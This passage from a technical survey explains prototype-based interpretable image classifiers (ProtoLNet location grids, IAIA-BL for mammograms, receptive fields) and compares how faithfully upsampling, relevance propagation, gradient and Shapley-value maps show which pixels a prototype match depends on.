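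The grid also enters the cluster and separation losses, which divide each squared distance by the cell's weight before taking the smallest. A squared distance of 0.2 counts as 0.1 where the weight is 2, but as 2 where the weight is 0.1, so a good match in a low-weight cell does little to lower the cluster loss. The separation loss instead pushes weights down where they don't help. Barnes and colleagues say this is why the finished grids are mostly near zero, although the loss has no explicit term for that.

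The weights have no explicit cap, so the network can raise a score by increasing a weight as well as by improving the match. In one of the paper's examples, a prototype contributes 8.8 points to the correct class. That number depends on both how closely the image matches the prototype and where, and a user has to look at the grid to separate the two.

Projection replaces the prototype's vector but leaves its grid unchanged. As Barnes and colleagues describe it, the search for the nearest training patch covers every position and uses the unscaled similarity, so it could in principle choose a patch from a position where the grid is close to zero. They run the three training stages up to five times, which lets prototypes and grids readjust after each replacement.

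The explanation then has two pictures per prototype: a patch of a training map and a grid shaded dark where a match counts. For the patch, Barnes and colleagues outline the matched cell's whole receptive field, whereas ProtoPNet uses a percentile box.

### Telling quadrants apart

Their first test uses artificial maps of 100 by 100 pixels, made of smoothed random noise with highs and lows added at the centres of the quadrants. A map belongs to class 0 if it has lows in the upper left and lower right, and to class 1 if it has highs in the upper left and lower left. All other maps belong to class 2.

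A small version with one cell per quadrant shows what the grid does. Map A has lows in the upper left and lower right, so it is in class 0. Map B has its lows in the other two quadrants and is in class 2. The prototype stands for a low, and its grid favours the upper left. (The numbers are made up.)

| Cell | Similarity, A | Similarity, B | Weight | Product, A | Product, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
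| Upper left | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 6.00 | 0.40 |
| Upper right | 0.2 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Lower left | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.28 |
| Lower right | 2.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Maximum | 3.0 | 3.0 | | 6.00 | 0.40 |

Both maps score 3.0 without the grid, but with it A scores 6.0 and B scores 0.4. A second prototype whose grid favours the lower right would add 5.6 points to A's score and 0.3 to B's.

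Class 0 needs both prototypes. A single grid with high weights in both corners would give about 6 points even to a map with a low in only one of them, because the maximum keeps only the better match. This suits class 2, where one wrong quadrant rules out class 0. The trained network seems to have worked this way. It recognised class 0 with two prototypes, one for each corner. One of its class 2 prototypes was a weak high with a grid that favoured both the upper left and the lower right.

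ProtoLNet classified 96% of the 1,800 test maps correctly, compared with 98% for the ordinary network it was built on. With the location grids switched off, accuracy fell to 32%, about the same as guessing. It could have done slightly better even without location, since a map without any lows can't belong to class 0 wherever its highs are. But the task was designed to need location, so the drop shows little more than that the grids work.

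### The Madden–Julian oscillation

The second test uses real weather. The Madden–Julian oscillation is a large system of tropical rain and wind that typically forms over the Indian Ocean and moves east into the western Pacific, in a cycle of 30 to 60 days. Meteorologists divide the cycle into eight phases by the system's approximate location. The network's task was to identify the phase from a single day's maps, with a ninth class for days when the oscillation was weak.

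Each input consists of three maps of the tropics, 17 grid points high and 105 wide. They show the east–west wind high in the atmosphere, the east–west wind near the surface, and the heat radiation escaping to space, which is low over tall rain clouds. Barnes and colleagues took daily maps for 1900 to 2010 from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. They removed the seasonal cycle and the average of the previous 120 days. Because consecutive days are alike, they split the data by whole years, using 89 for training and 22 for testing. The index that defines the phases comes from the same three variables, so this is a recognition task with a well-understood right answer.

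ProtoLNet named the correct phase on 73% of test days, where guessing would get about 11%. A version that didn't use location never exceeded 30%. The ordinary network underneath reached 58%, but when Barnes and colleagues repeated the training with six other random seeds, it was slightly ahead more often than ProtoLNet, so the 73% result doesn't prove that prototypes improve accuracy.

Each prototype comes from a past day. For 14 October 2008, which the network correctly placed in phase 2, the strongest prototype was the western Indian Ocean on 18 November 1914. Both days had easterly winds at high altitude, westerly winds lower down and increased rain cloud over the same region, and the grid gave high weight only to those longitudes. From phase 2 to phases 7 and 8, the leading prototypes and the high-weight areas of their grids move steadily east, as the oscillation does. A single day, 23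 March 1988, supplied the strongest prototype for 98% of the correctly classified phase 4 days.

The leading prototype for phase 1 lies over the middle of the Pacific, when one would expect the western Indian Ocean. The display is useful for revealing this mismatch, but it can't explain it. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the network may be responding to winds from an earlier event dying out or a new one forming, but they did not test this.

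### One grid for every variable

A ProtoLNet prototype is one vector that summarises all three variables, and it has one grid, so rain over the Indian Ocean can't count separately from wind over the Pacific. The user sees three maps for each prototype but not which variable produced the match.

*Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) gives each variable its own prototypes, and each prototype its own location grid if the task needs one. The same backbone processes every variable separately. The last layer starts from random weights, so it can learn that a variable matters for some classes and not for others. Narayanan and Bergen apply the method to the Madden–Julian oscillation and to land use in satellite images, and report accuracy comparable to that of standard networks.

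This makes it clear which variable matched, but the backbone never processes two variables together. Suppose the telling sign is that winds at two heights blow in opposite directions over one spot. The model can represent this only by adding the scores of two separate matches, using the grids to keep them in roughly the same area.

*Interpretable Prototype-Conditioned Adaptation for Weather Forecasting* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) presents ProtoCast, a model that also keeps variables apart but handles location differently. It predicts maps of temperature, humidity, wind and cloud up to 12 hours ahead. Each group of variables has 64 prototypes, shared by all places on the map. At every patch, the model compares recent conditions and their change over time with these prototypes, then uses a weighted mixture of the closest ones to correct its forecast there. Location therefore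 affects which prototypes a patch selects, but no learned grid rules any out in advance. ProtoCast came first on 13 of 16 accuracy measures on the global data. A user can split each local correction into contributions from individual prototypes, but only until the model mixes the groups of variables again to produce the forecast.

Two other projects from Elizabeth Barnes's group involve longer-range forecasts. *AI-Informed Model Analogs for Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Prediction* (Landsberg, Barnes and Newman, 2025) forecasts by finding similar earlier states, called analogs, in climate-model output. A neural network learns a mask of weights for choosing the analogs, so the mask is closely related to the location grid.

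Gordillo (2024), in *Application of an Interpretable Prototypical-Part Network to Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Climate Prediction*, used ProtoLNet to predict from a map of tropical rainfall whether places on the west coast of North America would be cold, average or warm two weeks later. (A journal version with Barnes followed in 2025.) There are too few years of observations to train the network, so he used 550 simulated years from a climate model. For Anchorage, 27 of 50 training runs beat guessing, compared with 8 of 50 for an ordinary network. With the random seed from one of the successful runs, ProtoLNet also beat guessing at 12 of 17 other locations. The cold prototypes mostly resembled La Niña and the warm ones El Niño, as meteorologists would expect.

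Gordillo then ran the projection step again on real weather, replacing each simulated prototype with the most similar patch from 62 years of reanalysis and leaving the grids and all other weights unchanged. One prototype for Vancouver changed from a February day in the simulated year 204 to 13 February 1971. Accuracy was close to what the simulated prototypes achieved on the same real data, and the model still beat guessing at every location where it had done so in the simulation. Two-week forecasts are hard, and the margins over guessing are modest. Still, this is a neat use of projection because it replaces simulated weather with real dates that a meteorologist can look up.

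### Marking the region by hand

A fixed grid works when every image has the same layout. It would be of little use for a tumour, which can appear anywhere in an X-ray. For such images, an expert can mark the relevant area in some of the training images, and training can penalise prototypes that respond outside it.

*IAIA-BL* (Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues, 2021) made prototypes count only in certain places when classifying breast masses in mammograms. The model classifies the edge of a mass, called its margin, as circumscribed (sharp), indistinct (blurred) or spiculated (with radiating spikes, a sign of cancer). The researchers first tried a plain ProtoPNet, which had high validation accuracy, but its maps highlighted areas medically irrelevant to the margin.

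A radiologist then marked the relevant parts of the margin on 30 images. From these marks, Barnett and colleagues made a mask for each image, with 0 at the relevant pixels and 1 everywhere else, and added a new term to the training loss:

Fine-annotation loss = sum over annotated images of
(the length of mask × stretched similarity map, for each prototype of the image's own class) + (the length of the whole similarity map, for each prototype of another class)

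"Length" here means the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose a map has four pixels with scores 3, 1, 0 and 2, and the radiologist marked the first two. For a prototype of the right class, the penalty counts only the last two pixels and equals 2. For a prototype of another class, it counts all four and is about 3.7, because that prototype shouldn't respond to this image at all. A prototype could also avoid the penalty by matching nothing, but the cluster loss discourages that.

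For images without detailed marks, the loss can use the area of the whole lesion as its mask. The loss applies only during training, so a new mammogram needs no marks. Barnett and colleagues also replaced the maximum similarity with the average over the nine most similar cells out of 196, which lets a prototype use several parts of the same margin.

The collection has 1,136 images from 484 patients, but only 516 show one of the three margin types, and 78 of those were the test set. The table compares IAIA-BL with ProtoPNet and with VGG-16, an ordinary network whose predictions are explained with two kinds of saliency map. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The other rows give activation precision, the share of a map's most highly activated 5 per cent of pixels that lie in the marked area.

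| | IAIA-BL | ProtoPNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, margin type | 0.951 | 0.911 | 0.947 |
| Activation precision, whole lesion | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.45 and 0.53 |
| Activation precision, marked margin | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.21 and 0.24 |

The AUROC intervals overlap, and Barnett and colleagues credit both the averaging and the marks with improving performance. The difference in activation precision on the lesion is much clearer, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.92 to 0.97 and 0.34 to 0.68, but this metric measures almost exactly what the loss trains the model to do. Still, 30 marked images, along with the lesion areas, were enough to move the highlighted regions on new mammograms too.

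A second stage predicts cancer from the three margin scores alone. Its AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.87 for an unrestricted VGG-16 and 0.91 for radiologists, who had more information.

Even in IAIA-BL, less than half of the highlighted area falls on the marked margin. *FPN-IAIA-BL* (Yang, Kishore and colleagues, 2024), a successor from the same group, reports that IAIA-BL's prototypes often covered more than the margin and sometimes the entire lesion. The new model adds finer feature maps, up to 56 by 56 cells instead of 14 by 14, and lets users set the penalty separately for each pair of classes. Its example maps follow the margin more closely, but the average AUROC fell to 0.88, which Yang and colleagues attribute to a larger network that is harder to train. Prototypes for indistinct margins still often responded outside the lesion, perhaps because healthy tissue also has soft boundaries.

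Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, reports more favorable results for plain ProtoPNet on breast masses in mammograms, where its explanations agreed with a radiologist's view. A radiologist can judge whether a highlighted region makes medical sense, but not whether the model's score came from that region.

### The pixels behind a permitted match

Location grids and annotation losses control where a match can add to the score, but they don't control which pixels influence that score, because each cell also carries information from the areas around it.

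Gordillo's network has four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 kernels, each followed by pooling that halves the map's height and width. Neighbouring cells of the final feature map are therefore 16 input grid points apart, but each can depend on a square of 46 by 46 points, or roughly 43 degrees of latitude by 57 of longitude. Rain in an area where the location grid is zero can still change the score of a nearby cell where the weight is high. ProtoLNet outlines the whole receptive field, so the outline at least includes such points, though it doesn't show the user which of them mattered.

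IAIA-BL's stretched heat maps offer no such protection. If a pattern in healthy tissue raises the score of a cell on the margin, the fine-annotation loss does not penalize it, because the mask applies to the scores and not to the X-ray. Activation precision measures where the high scores lie, although Barnett and colleagues describe it as the proportion of the information used that comes from the relevant region. Carmichael and colleagues argue that in existing part-prototype networks the location of the high scores can be very different from the source of the information, because a match can depend on the entire image even when its heat map covers only a part.

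## Why might the box miss what the score depends on?

No pixel outside a cell's receptive field can change the cell's vector. The field's size depends only on the network's architecture, so anyone can calculate it before training.

### How far a cell reaches

A single pixel has a receptive field one pixel wide. Each layer then widens the field according to the rule

r_new = r + (k − 1) × step

Here r is the width so far, and k is the width of the layer's kernel, the small window it slides over its input. The step is the distance in image pixels between neighbouring cells of that input. It starts at 1. A layer with a stride of 2 moves its window two cells at a time, which doubles the step for all later layers.

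| Layer | k | Step | Calculation | Width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | | | | 1 |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 1 + 2 × 1 | 3 |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 3 | 1 | 3 + 2 × 1 | 5 |
| 2 by 2 pooling, stride 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 + 1 × 1 | 6 |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 3 | 2 | 6 + 2 × 2 | 10 |
| 3 by 3 convolution | 3 | 2 | 10 + 2 × 2 | 14 |

At the end of VGG-16's convolutional layers, the receptive field is 212 pixels wide, according to *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019). The paper gives 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,507 for ResNet-152. ProtoPNet's photographs are only 224 pixels wide.

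Near the edges of the map, part of a cell's receptive field falls outside the image. In VGG-16, the middle cell of the 7 by 7 map can depend on 212 by 212 pixels (90 per cent of the image), while a corner cell can depend on 122 by 122 (30 per cent). The average over all 49 cells is 52.5 per cent. In ResNet-50, every cell can depend on the whole image.

Carmichael and colleagues found that most backbones in earlier prototype models have a mean receptive field of 100 per cent of the image. They name VGG-19 as the lowest, at about 70 per cent, but their results table lists 52.5 per cent for VGG-16, which Chen and colleagues also used. Even a corner cell of VGG-16 can depend on about six times as many pixels as the top 5 per cent that the box encloses.

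A large receptive field doesn't by itself put the box in the wrong place. Araujo and colleagues also derive where each field is centred. In VGG-16, the centres fall exactly in the middle of the 32-pixel squares that upsampling assigns to the cells. In their version of ResNet-50, the centres lie 13.5 pixels up and to the left of the middle, which is less than half a cell. The architecture of these networks therefore roughly supports the assumption that a cell's place in the grid corresponds to a place in the photograph, but it doesn't determine which pixels within the field the learned weights use.

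### A bright pixel in the wrong corner

In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) constructed a tiny network whose weights make the drawing method fail. The image has 3 by 3 pixels, all 0 except for a 1 at the top left. It passes through two convolutional layers with the same 3 by 3 kernel, which has a weight of 1 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. Each layer therefore copies only the top-left value in each window.

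```
Image       After layer 1     After layer 2
1 0 0       0 0 0             0 0
0 0 0       0 1 0             0 1
0 0 0       0 0 0
```

Both layers first surround their input with a border of zeros. In the first layer, the window centred on the middle pixel has the bright pixel at its top-left corner, so the 1 moves to the middle. Every other window has a 0 in that corner.

The second layer has a stride of 2, so it has only four windows. All except the bottom-right one have a border zero in their top-left corner. The bottom-right window has the middle cell there, and it copies the 1. Stretching the resulting 2 by 2 map over the image highlights the bottom right, although the map's bottom-right cell is active only because of the bright pixel at the top left of the image.

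The receptive field of the bottom-right cell is centred on the bottom-right pixel, where the drawing method puts it, but the field is five pixels wide and all the influence comes from its top-left corner. If the 1 in each kernel were in the middle instead, the bright pixel would activate the top-left cell and the highlight would be correct. The drawing method doesn't use the weights, so it is the same in both cases. In VGG-16, thirteen convolutions that all shifted the signal in the same direction could displace it by 90 pixels.

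Carmichael and colleagues point out that transposing the feature map, which swaps its rows and columns, would destroy its correspondence with the image. ProtoPNet keeps a prototype's highest score wherever it occurs, so the scores and predictions would stay the same, but a box at the top right would move to the bottom left. ProtoPNet's training losses do not favour the version with the correct boxes.

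These examples prove that upsampling isn't guaranteed to highlight the region the score depends on. They don't show that trained networks usually misplace the region, since nobody builds a backbone that ends with a transposition, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would make every kernel skewed in the same direction.

### Four axioms and the steps that break them

Wolf and colleagues use their example as part of a broader argument that ProtoPNet breaks four of the six axioms they list. These axioms are conditions that earlier researchers proposed for attribution methods, which give each pixel an amount of credit, called its attribution, for a network's output.

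| Axiom | Requirement | Step that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs | The logarithm that turns distances into similarities |
| Completeness | The attributions add up to the difference in output between two inputs | Taking the score from one cell but colouring the whole map |
| Dummy | A pixel that the output doesn't depend on gets zero | Upsampling, as in the example above |
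| Sensitivity | A pixel whose change alters the output gets a non-zero attribution | The cut-off at the 95th percentile |

Some of these violations matter more than others. The complaint about linearity applies to a map of distances, which Wolf and colleagues analyse. Chen and colleagues instead map similarities, calculated after the logarithm, and the class total is a weighted sum of those scores. Deformable ProtoPNet has no logarithm because its score is a mean of cosines.

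ProtoPNet fails completeness by a wide margin. If a head prototype scores 2.40 and the stretched map averages only 0.1 per pixel, the map's 50,176 values add up to about 5,000 rather than 2.40. A heat map can still show where a match lies without dividing the score among the pixels, so this failure mainly means that the map's colours can't be read as shares of the score.

A user is likely to infer from a box that the pixels inside it matter and the pixels outside don't. The dummy and sensitivity axioms come closest to that inference. The percentile cut-off breaks sensitivity whenever more than 5 per cent of the pixels influence the score, no matter how accurately the map is placed. Taking the maximum also conflicts with the dummy axiom, because the map colours cells that did not supply the score. Those cells aren't completely irrelevant, though, because a change in the photograph could make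 one of them the new best match.

To satisfy all the axioms, Wolf and colleagues replace the stretched map with estimated Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is its average effect on the score when it is added to each possible combination of the other pixels. The new maps did much better in their deletion tests and cover most of the bird and often much of the background. Wolf and colleagues conclude that the network maps features to "an arbitrary position in latent space", meaning an arbitrary cell of the feature map. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because a dependence region centred on the right cell but much larger than the box would also produce such maps.

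### Influence is strongest near the centre

We have good reason to expect boxes from convolutional networks to be roughly in the right place, because a pixel in the middle of a receptive field can affect the cell through many paths across the layers, while a pixel in the corner has only one. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences.

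Take four convolutions with 3 by 3 kernels and a stride of 1. The receptive field is nine pixels wide, and along one dimension the numbers of routes are

1, 4, 10, 16, 19, 16, 10, 4, 1

In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has 19 × 19 = 361 routes and each corner pixel has one. If all the weights are equal, a pixel's influence is proportional to its number of routes, and the middle 5 by 5 pixels have 77 per cent of the total.

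With more layers, the pattern approaches a bell curve, whose standard deviation for n layers with equal weights is

√(n(k² − 1) / 12)

Quadrupling the number of layers thus doubles the spread of the influence but makes the full receptive field almost four times as wide. Luo and colleagues call the area with non-negligible influence the effective receptive field. Its size grows with the square root of depth, so it covers a smaller share of the full field in deeper networks. In their artificial networks, its size grew as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5.

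The centre of the bell curve depends on where the kernels' weights lie on average. If the weights are off-centre in different directions from kernel to kernel, the offsets largely cancel out and the centre stays near the middle of the field. If every kernel has all its weight in the top-left corner, as in Wolf and colleagues' counterexample network, the bell curve shrinks to a single point in the corner of the field.

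The proof relies on strong assumptions, such as identical weights (or random weights with the same variance) in every layer, and needs extra independence conditions if the network has ReLU steps. Later work supports the general picture. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) derives the same square-root growth by treating convolution as a kind of diffusion, again assuming uniform filters. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) describes the same contrast between a square theoretical field and a bell-shaped effective one, using gradients averaged over many images.

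Training widens the effective field. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to label every part of street scenes from the CamVid dataset. Its full receptive field was 505 pixels wide, but its effective field grew during training from only about 100 pixels across to about 150, which is 30 per cent of the full width and roughly 7 per cent of the area.

This result supports the box's location more than its size. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a circle 150 pixels across would cover about 35 per cent of the image, seven times the 5 per cent that sets the box's size. The comparison is rough because a bird classifier is a different network with a different task. It only has to name a species, so it doesn't have to keep track of where things are, as a network that labels every part of a street must.

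Luo and colleagues also measure influence by the derivative, which describes the effect of very small changes to a pixel, so it doesn't show what would happen if someone painted out the tail. Their theory describes averages over weights and images, so one prototype's match in one photograph may still depend heavily on pixels far from the centre.

### Transformers start with the whole image

A vision transformer has no such bias towards the centre. Attention mixes all the tokens in every layer, so each token's receptive field is the entire image from the first layer. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats a token's information as local only if it comes from processing a single patch without influence from others. By that strict definition, a token's information normally stops being local after the first layer of ordinary attention.

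Attention can still learn to stay local. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, measured how far each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) looks on average, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. With basic training on the small images of CIFAR-100, the lowest value for any head was 0.316. With a modern training recipe, it fell to 0.008. They traced the change to CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. But the transformer was small, and the effect was in its early layers. Later layers can still mix distant patches.

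Such mixing seems to move information about the object into the background. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) compared each patch with the class token, which summarises the whole image. The most similar patch lay inside the object's bounding box in 42.7% of images for a standard transformer and 68.4% for a ResNet, where they used the average of all patches as the summary. Masking the half of the patches most similar to the summary hardly affected the transformer's accuracy, while masking the least similar ones sharply reduced it. They infer that information about the object had spread into background tokens.

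Restricting every attention layer to small windows in a smaller transformer raised the share of images with the top patch inside the box from 50.1% to 59.8%, but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. The score in this experiment measures resemblance to a summary of the image, not to a part prototype. Still, if a background token contains information about a bird, a prototype could match that token, and the outlined patch would show only leaves.

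*Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) examines DINOv2, a family of transformers that learn from unlabelled images. Earlier researchers had found that its large versions store information about the whole image in some patch tokens, so they added spare tokens, called registers, to hold it instead. The registers also make the attention maps look cleaner. In the two smaller models, the patches selected by attention account almost completely for the image summary, but in the two larger ones the summary depends heavily on the registers. A clean attention map is therefore weak evidence that the model used the highlighted patches.

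Whether a token still describes its own patch depends on the training task and the size of the model. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers with and without iBOT, a task used in DINOv2 and DINOv3 in which the network predicts the features of hidden patches. They tested whether they could use a crop's tokens to locate it in the original image, and whether a linear formula could recover a patch's colours and textures from its token.

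In the two smaller models, iBOT reduced the share of correct matches by 11.8 and 16.9 percentage points but left colour and texture about as easy to recover. In the two larger models, it raised that share by 3.3 and 4.0 points but made colour and texture harder to recover from the last layer. A prototype explanation needs both correct matches and recoverable colour and texture, because it shows the user where the match is and implies that the two patches look alike. Neither test measures how much information a token has absorbed from the rest of the image, so a token could pass both and still contain a great deal of it.

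Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested the effect of this outside information in classifiers that explain their decisions through image regions. They passed each explained region through the transformer with all other patch tokens removed. They then retrained the last layers under the same restriction to see how much accuracy each model could recover. The figures are percentages of CUB test images classified correctly.

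| Model | Whole image | Regions alone | Regions alone, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet with a transformer backbone | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |

ProtoPFormer is another prototype model, and PDiscoFormer divides the bird into a fixed set of learned parts. ProtoViT's accuracy falls almost to the 0.5% expected from guessing. Some of the initial loss must come from testing a transformer on a handful of patches when it was trained on complete photographs. Retraining reduces this problem, but the three prototype models remain 29 to 67 points below their original accuracy. PDiscoFormer recovers nearly all of its accuracy, so a model can classify birds from isolated regions when those regions contain enough of the bird. ProtoViT's regions seem to be partly responsible for its low accuracy,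 which rose to 44.8% when Tomczyk and colleagues gave it their own parts instead.

Tomczyk and colleagues also painted over each explained region with the image's mean colour and measured how much of the region's reported evidence remained. For the three prototype models, 82 to 84 per cent remained. They attribute this to the rest of the image, although some of it could be a minimum score that almost any picture would receive. Their own classifier retained 86.0 per cent with full attention, but a version that processes each part separately retained only 5.9 per cent, so in that model, at least, nearly all of the remaining evidence depended on attention between parts.

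## Which pixel maps find what a match depends on?

Upsampling doesn't use the network's weights. To find the dependence region, a method has to work back from the prototype's score to the pixels, either through the network's layers or by estimating what happens when pixels are missing. Researchers have adapted three such methods from work on ordinary classifiers. All three take longer than upsampling, and which one produces the best map sometimes depends on the test used to compare them.

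### Passing the score back through the layers

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced prototypical relevance propagation, or PRP, which divides a prototype's score among the pixels. It extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method for explaining a classifier's output, and works as follows:

1. The whole score goes to the best-matching cell. All other cells get zero.
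2. The cell divides the score among its channels, the individual numbers in its vector. A channel's share is proportional to 1 / (d + ε), where d is the squared difference between the cell and the prototype in that channel.
3. Each channel passes its share down to the values in the layer below, in proportion to how much each one raised it. This step repeats through the backbone, layer by layer.
4. At the first layer, a slightly different rule, which takes the lowest and highest possible pixel values into account, assigns the shares to pixels.

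The head prototype from the first section scored 2.40 at a squared distance of 0.1. Suppose its vector had only three channels, with squared differences of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.05. Splitting the score in proportion to their reciprocals (100, 25 and 20) gives the channels about 1.66, 0.41 and 0.33. If the first channel's value came from three inputs that contributed 3, 1 and −2, the first input gets 1.24, the second gets 0.41, and the third gets nothing because its contribution is negative.

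PRP ignores negative contributions, so its map shows only what supported the match. The second step also treats a channel as close agreement when both vectors are near zero there, so a feature that both patches lack can get as much credit as one they share. On the prototype's own training photograph, every difference is zero, so all channels get equal credit.

A PRP map is finer than an upsampled one and can mark two separate areas that feed the same cell. In one horse photograph, the upsampled map highlighted a corner containing both grass and a photographer's watermark, while the PRP map highlighted the watermark's lettering.

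### Averaging gradients over noisy copies

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a pixel changes slightly. A single gradient map tends to be erratic, so Xu-Darme and colleagues used SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. They made ten copies of each photograph, added random noise with a standard deviation of a fifth of the range of pixel values, and computed the gradient of the best cell's score for each copy.

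Xu-Darme and colleagues then multiplied the average gradient by the pixel's value to estimate how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the score rises by 0.5 for every unit of brightness and the pixel has a brightness of 4, its estimated contribution is 2. This estimate would be exact if the network were linear and had no constant terms. Finally, for both these maps and the PRP maps, they averaged the three colour channels, took the absolute value and blurred the result slightly.

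The noise also helps when the image is the prototype's own training photograph. After projection, the prototype matches that photograph perfectly, so the score is at its peak and the ordinary gradient is zero for every pixel. Adding noise moves the image off that peak, where the gradient is no longer zero.

Both methods require only modest computation. On a laptop graphics card, one PRP map took about 1.4 times as long as ten noisy gradients.

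### Estimating Shapley values

ProtoPFaith, the method of Wolf and colleagues, measures what each pixel adds when other pixels are missing. Suppose a score is 0 without pixels A and B, 1 with A alone, 0 with B alone and 3 with both. A adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2. B adds 0 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, so its value is 1. The two values add up to 3, the full effect of having both pixels.

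An exact calculation for a photograph of 50,176 pixels would need 2 to the power 50,175 combinations for each pixel, so ProtoPFaith uses an approximation called DASP. DASP describes all combinations of a given size by a mean and a variance instead of running the network on each one. Wolf and colleagues convert every layer to take in means and variances and pass on new ones, and they derive the formulas for the prototype distance themselves. The program then compares the expected distance with and without the pixel for several sizes of combination and averages the differences.

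The approximation treats the numbers within a layer as independent, although neighbouring cells have much in common. It is also slow, and one image took about 90 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with 32 network evaluations per input feature.

ProtoPFaith explains the squared distance to a prototype. To satisfy the linearity axiom, Wolf and colleagues drop the logarithm from ProtoPNet's similarity score, which changes the model. In the original ProtoPNet, reducing the squared distance from 0.10 to 0.01 adds 2.21 points to the score, while reducing it from 1.09 to 1.00 adds only 0.04. Without the logarithm, the two reductions count equally. The logarithm doesn't affect which of two cells matches a prototype better, but it affects how much a small departure from a near-perfect match lowers the score, and therefore how much credit a pixel should get for preventing it.

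### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map ranks pixels correctly, masking the highest-ranked ones should make the score fall quickly. Xu-Darme and colleagues tested this by blackening the top-ranked pixels in steps of 0.1%, up to 2% of the image, or about 1,000 pixels. At each step they divided the new score by the original one. They measured the score at the cell that had matched best in the unmasked photograph, even if another cell now matched better.

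Plotting this ratio against the masked area gives a deletion curve. The researchers summarized the curve by the area under it, scaled so that 200 means the score never changed. A lower number indicates a better map, and half the number is the average percentage of the score that remained.

The table gives two results for each map, the first for the prototypes' own training photographs and the second for matches in test photographs. The last column comes from *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the study that added a map of random values as a baseline. That paper's figures run from 0 to 1, so the table shows them multiplied by 200.

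| Model, backbone and images | Upsampling | PRP | Noisy gradients | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped CUB | 82 / 148 | 77 / 139 | 74 / 136 | 154 / 188 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped CUB | 78 / 142 | 62 / 121 | 74 / 132 | 154 / 186 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cars | 91 / 176 | 61 / 136 | 68 / 141 | 120 / 188 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full CUB | 196 / 190 | 153 / 130 | 181 / 164 | 198 / 196 |
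| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, cars | 192 / 181 | 150 / 142 | 175 / 168 | 198 / 194 |

For a single ProtoTree prototype, an area of 196 means that an average of 98% of the score remained as the masked part of the image grew to 2%. On ProtoTree's scale of 0 to 1, a match that started at 0.80 would have averaged 0.78 during the test. With PRP choosing the pixels to mask, an area of 153 means the same match would have averaged about 0.61. For a ProtoPNet trained on cars, a match that started at 4.00 would have averaged 1.82 with upsampling (an area of 91) and 1.22 with PRP (61).

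Some photographs show a much sharper contrast. In one example, masking pixels according to the upsampled map had almost no effect on the score. Masking 1% of the pixels according to the noisy gradients cut the score to 2% of its original value, and PRP produced the same drop with 0.5%, or about 250 pixels. But results varied widely between images. For ProtoTree's bird prototypes, masking according to PRP left an average of 78% of the score in the shorter version, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, so for many prototypes masking PRP's pixels also had little effect.

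Upsampling was the worst of the three real methods in every row, and for ProtoTree it was barely better than random. For ProtoPNet it was clearly better than random, and on cropped birds it was fairly close to the other two. Xu-Darme and colleagues suggest that cropping explains this, because the bird fills more of the picture and is harder to miss.

Maps can be compared fairly within each row, but comparing one model with another is riskier. ProtoPNet's logarithm makes its score very sensitive near a perfect match. If masking raises the squared distance d² from 0 to 0.01, a ProtoPNet score falls by half, from 9.21 to 4.61. ProtoTree computes its similarity as e to the power −d², so the same change lowers its score only from 1 to 0.99. This difference alone could produce much of the gap between 78 and 196 on the training photographs.

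ProtoPNet and ProtoTree use different formulas for the similarity score, which also complicates an estimate of how much of the image each match uses. Xu-Darme and colleagues extended the deletion to 10% of the image, using PRP to choose the pixels. The average score of ProtoPNet's ResNet-50 prototypes fell below a fifth of its original value before 2% of the image was gone. The same drop took about 7% for ProtoTree's prototypes and for those of the ProtoPNet with VGG-19, and the researchers infer that these prototypes depend on larger areas. That is a reasonable reading for the two ProtoPNets, since both use the same score. But the score falls to a fifth at a squared distance of only 0.19 in ProtoPNet, compared with 1.61 in ProtoTree, so ProtoTree's extra 5% of the image may partly reflect its formula.

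### Prototypes that seem to lie on the background

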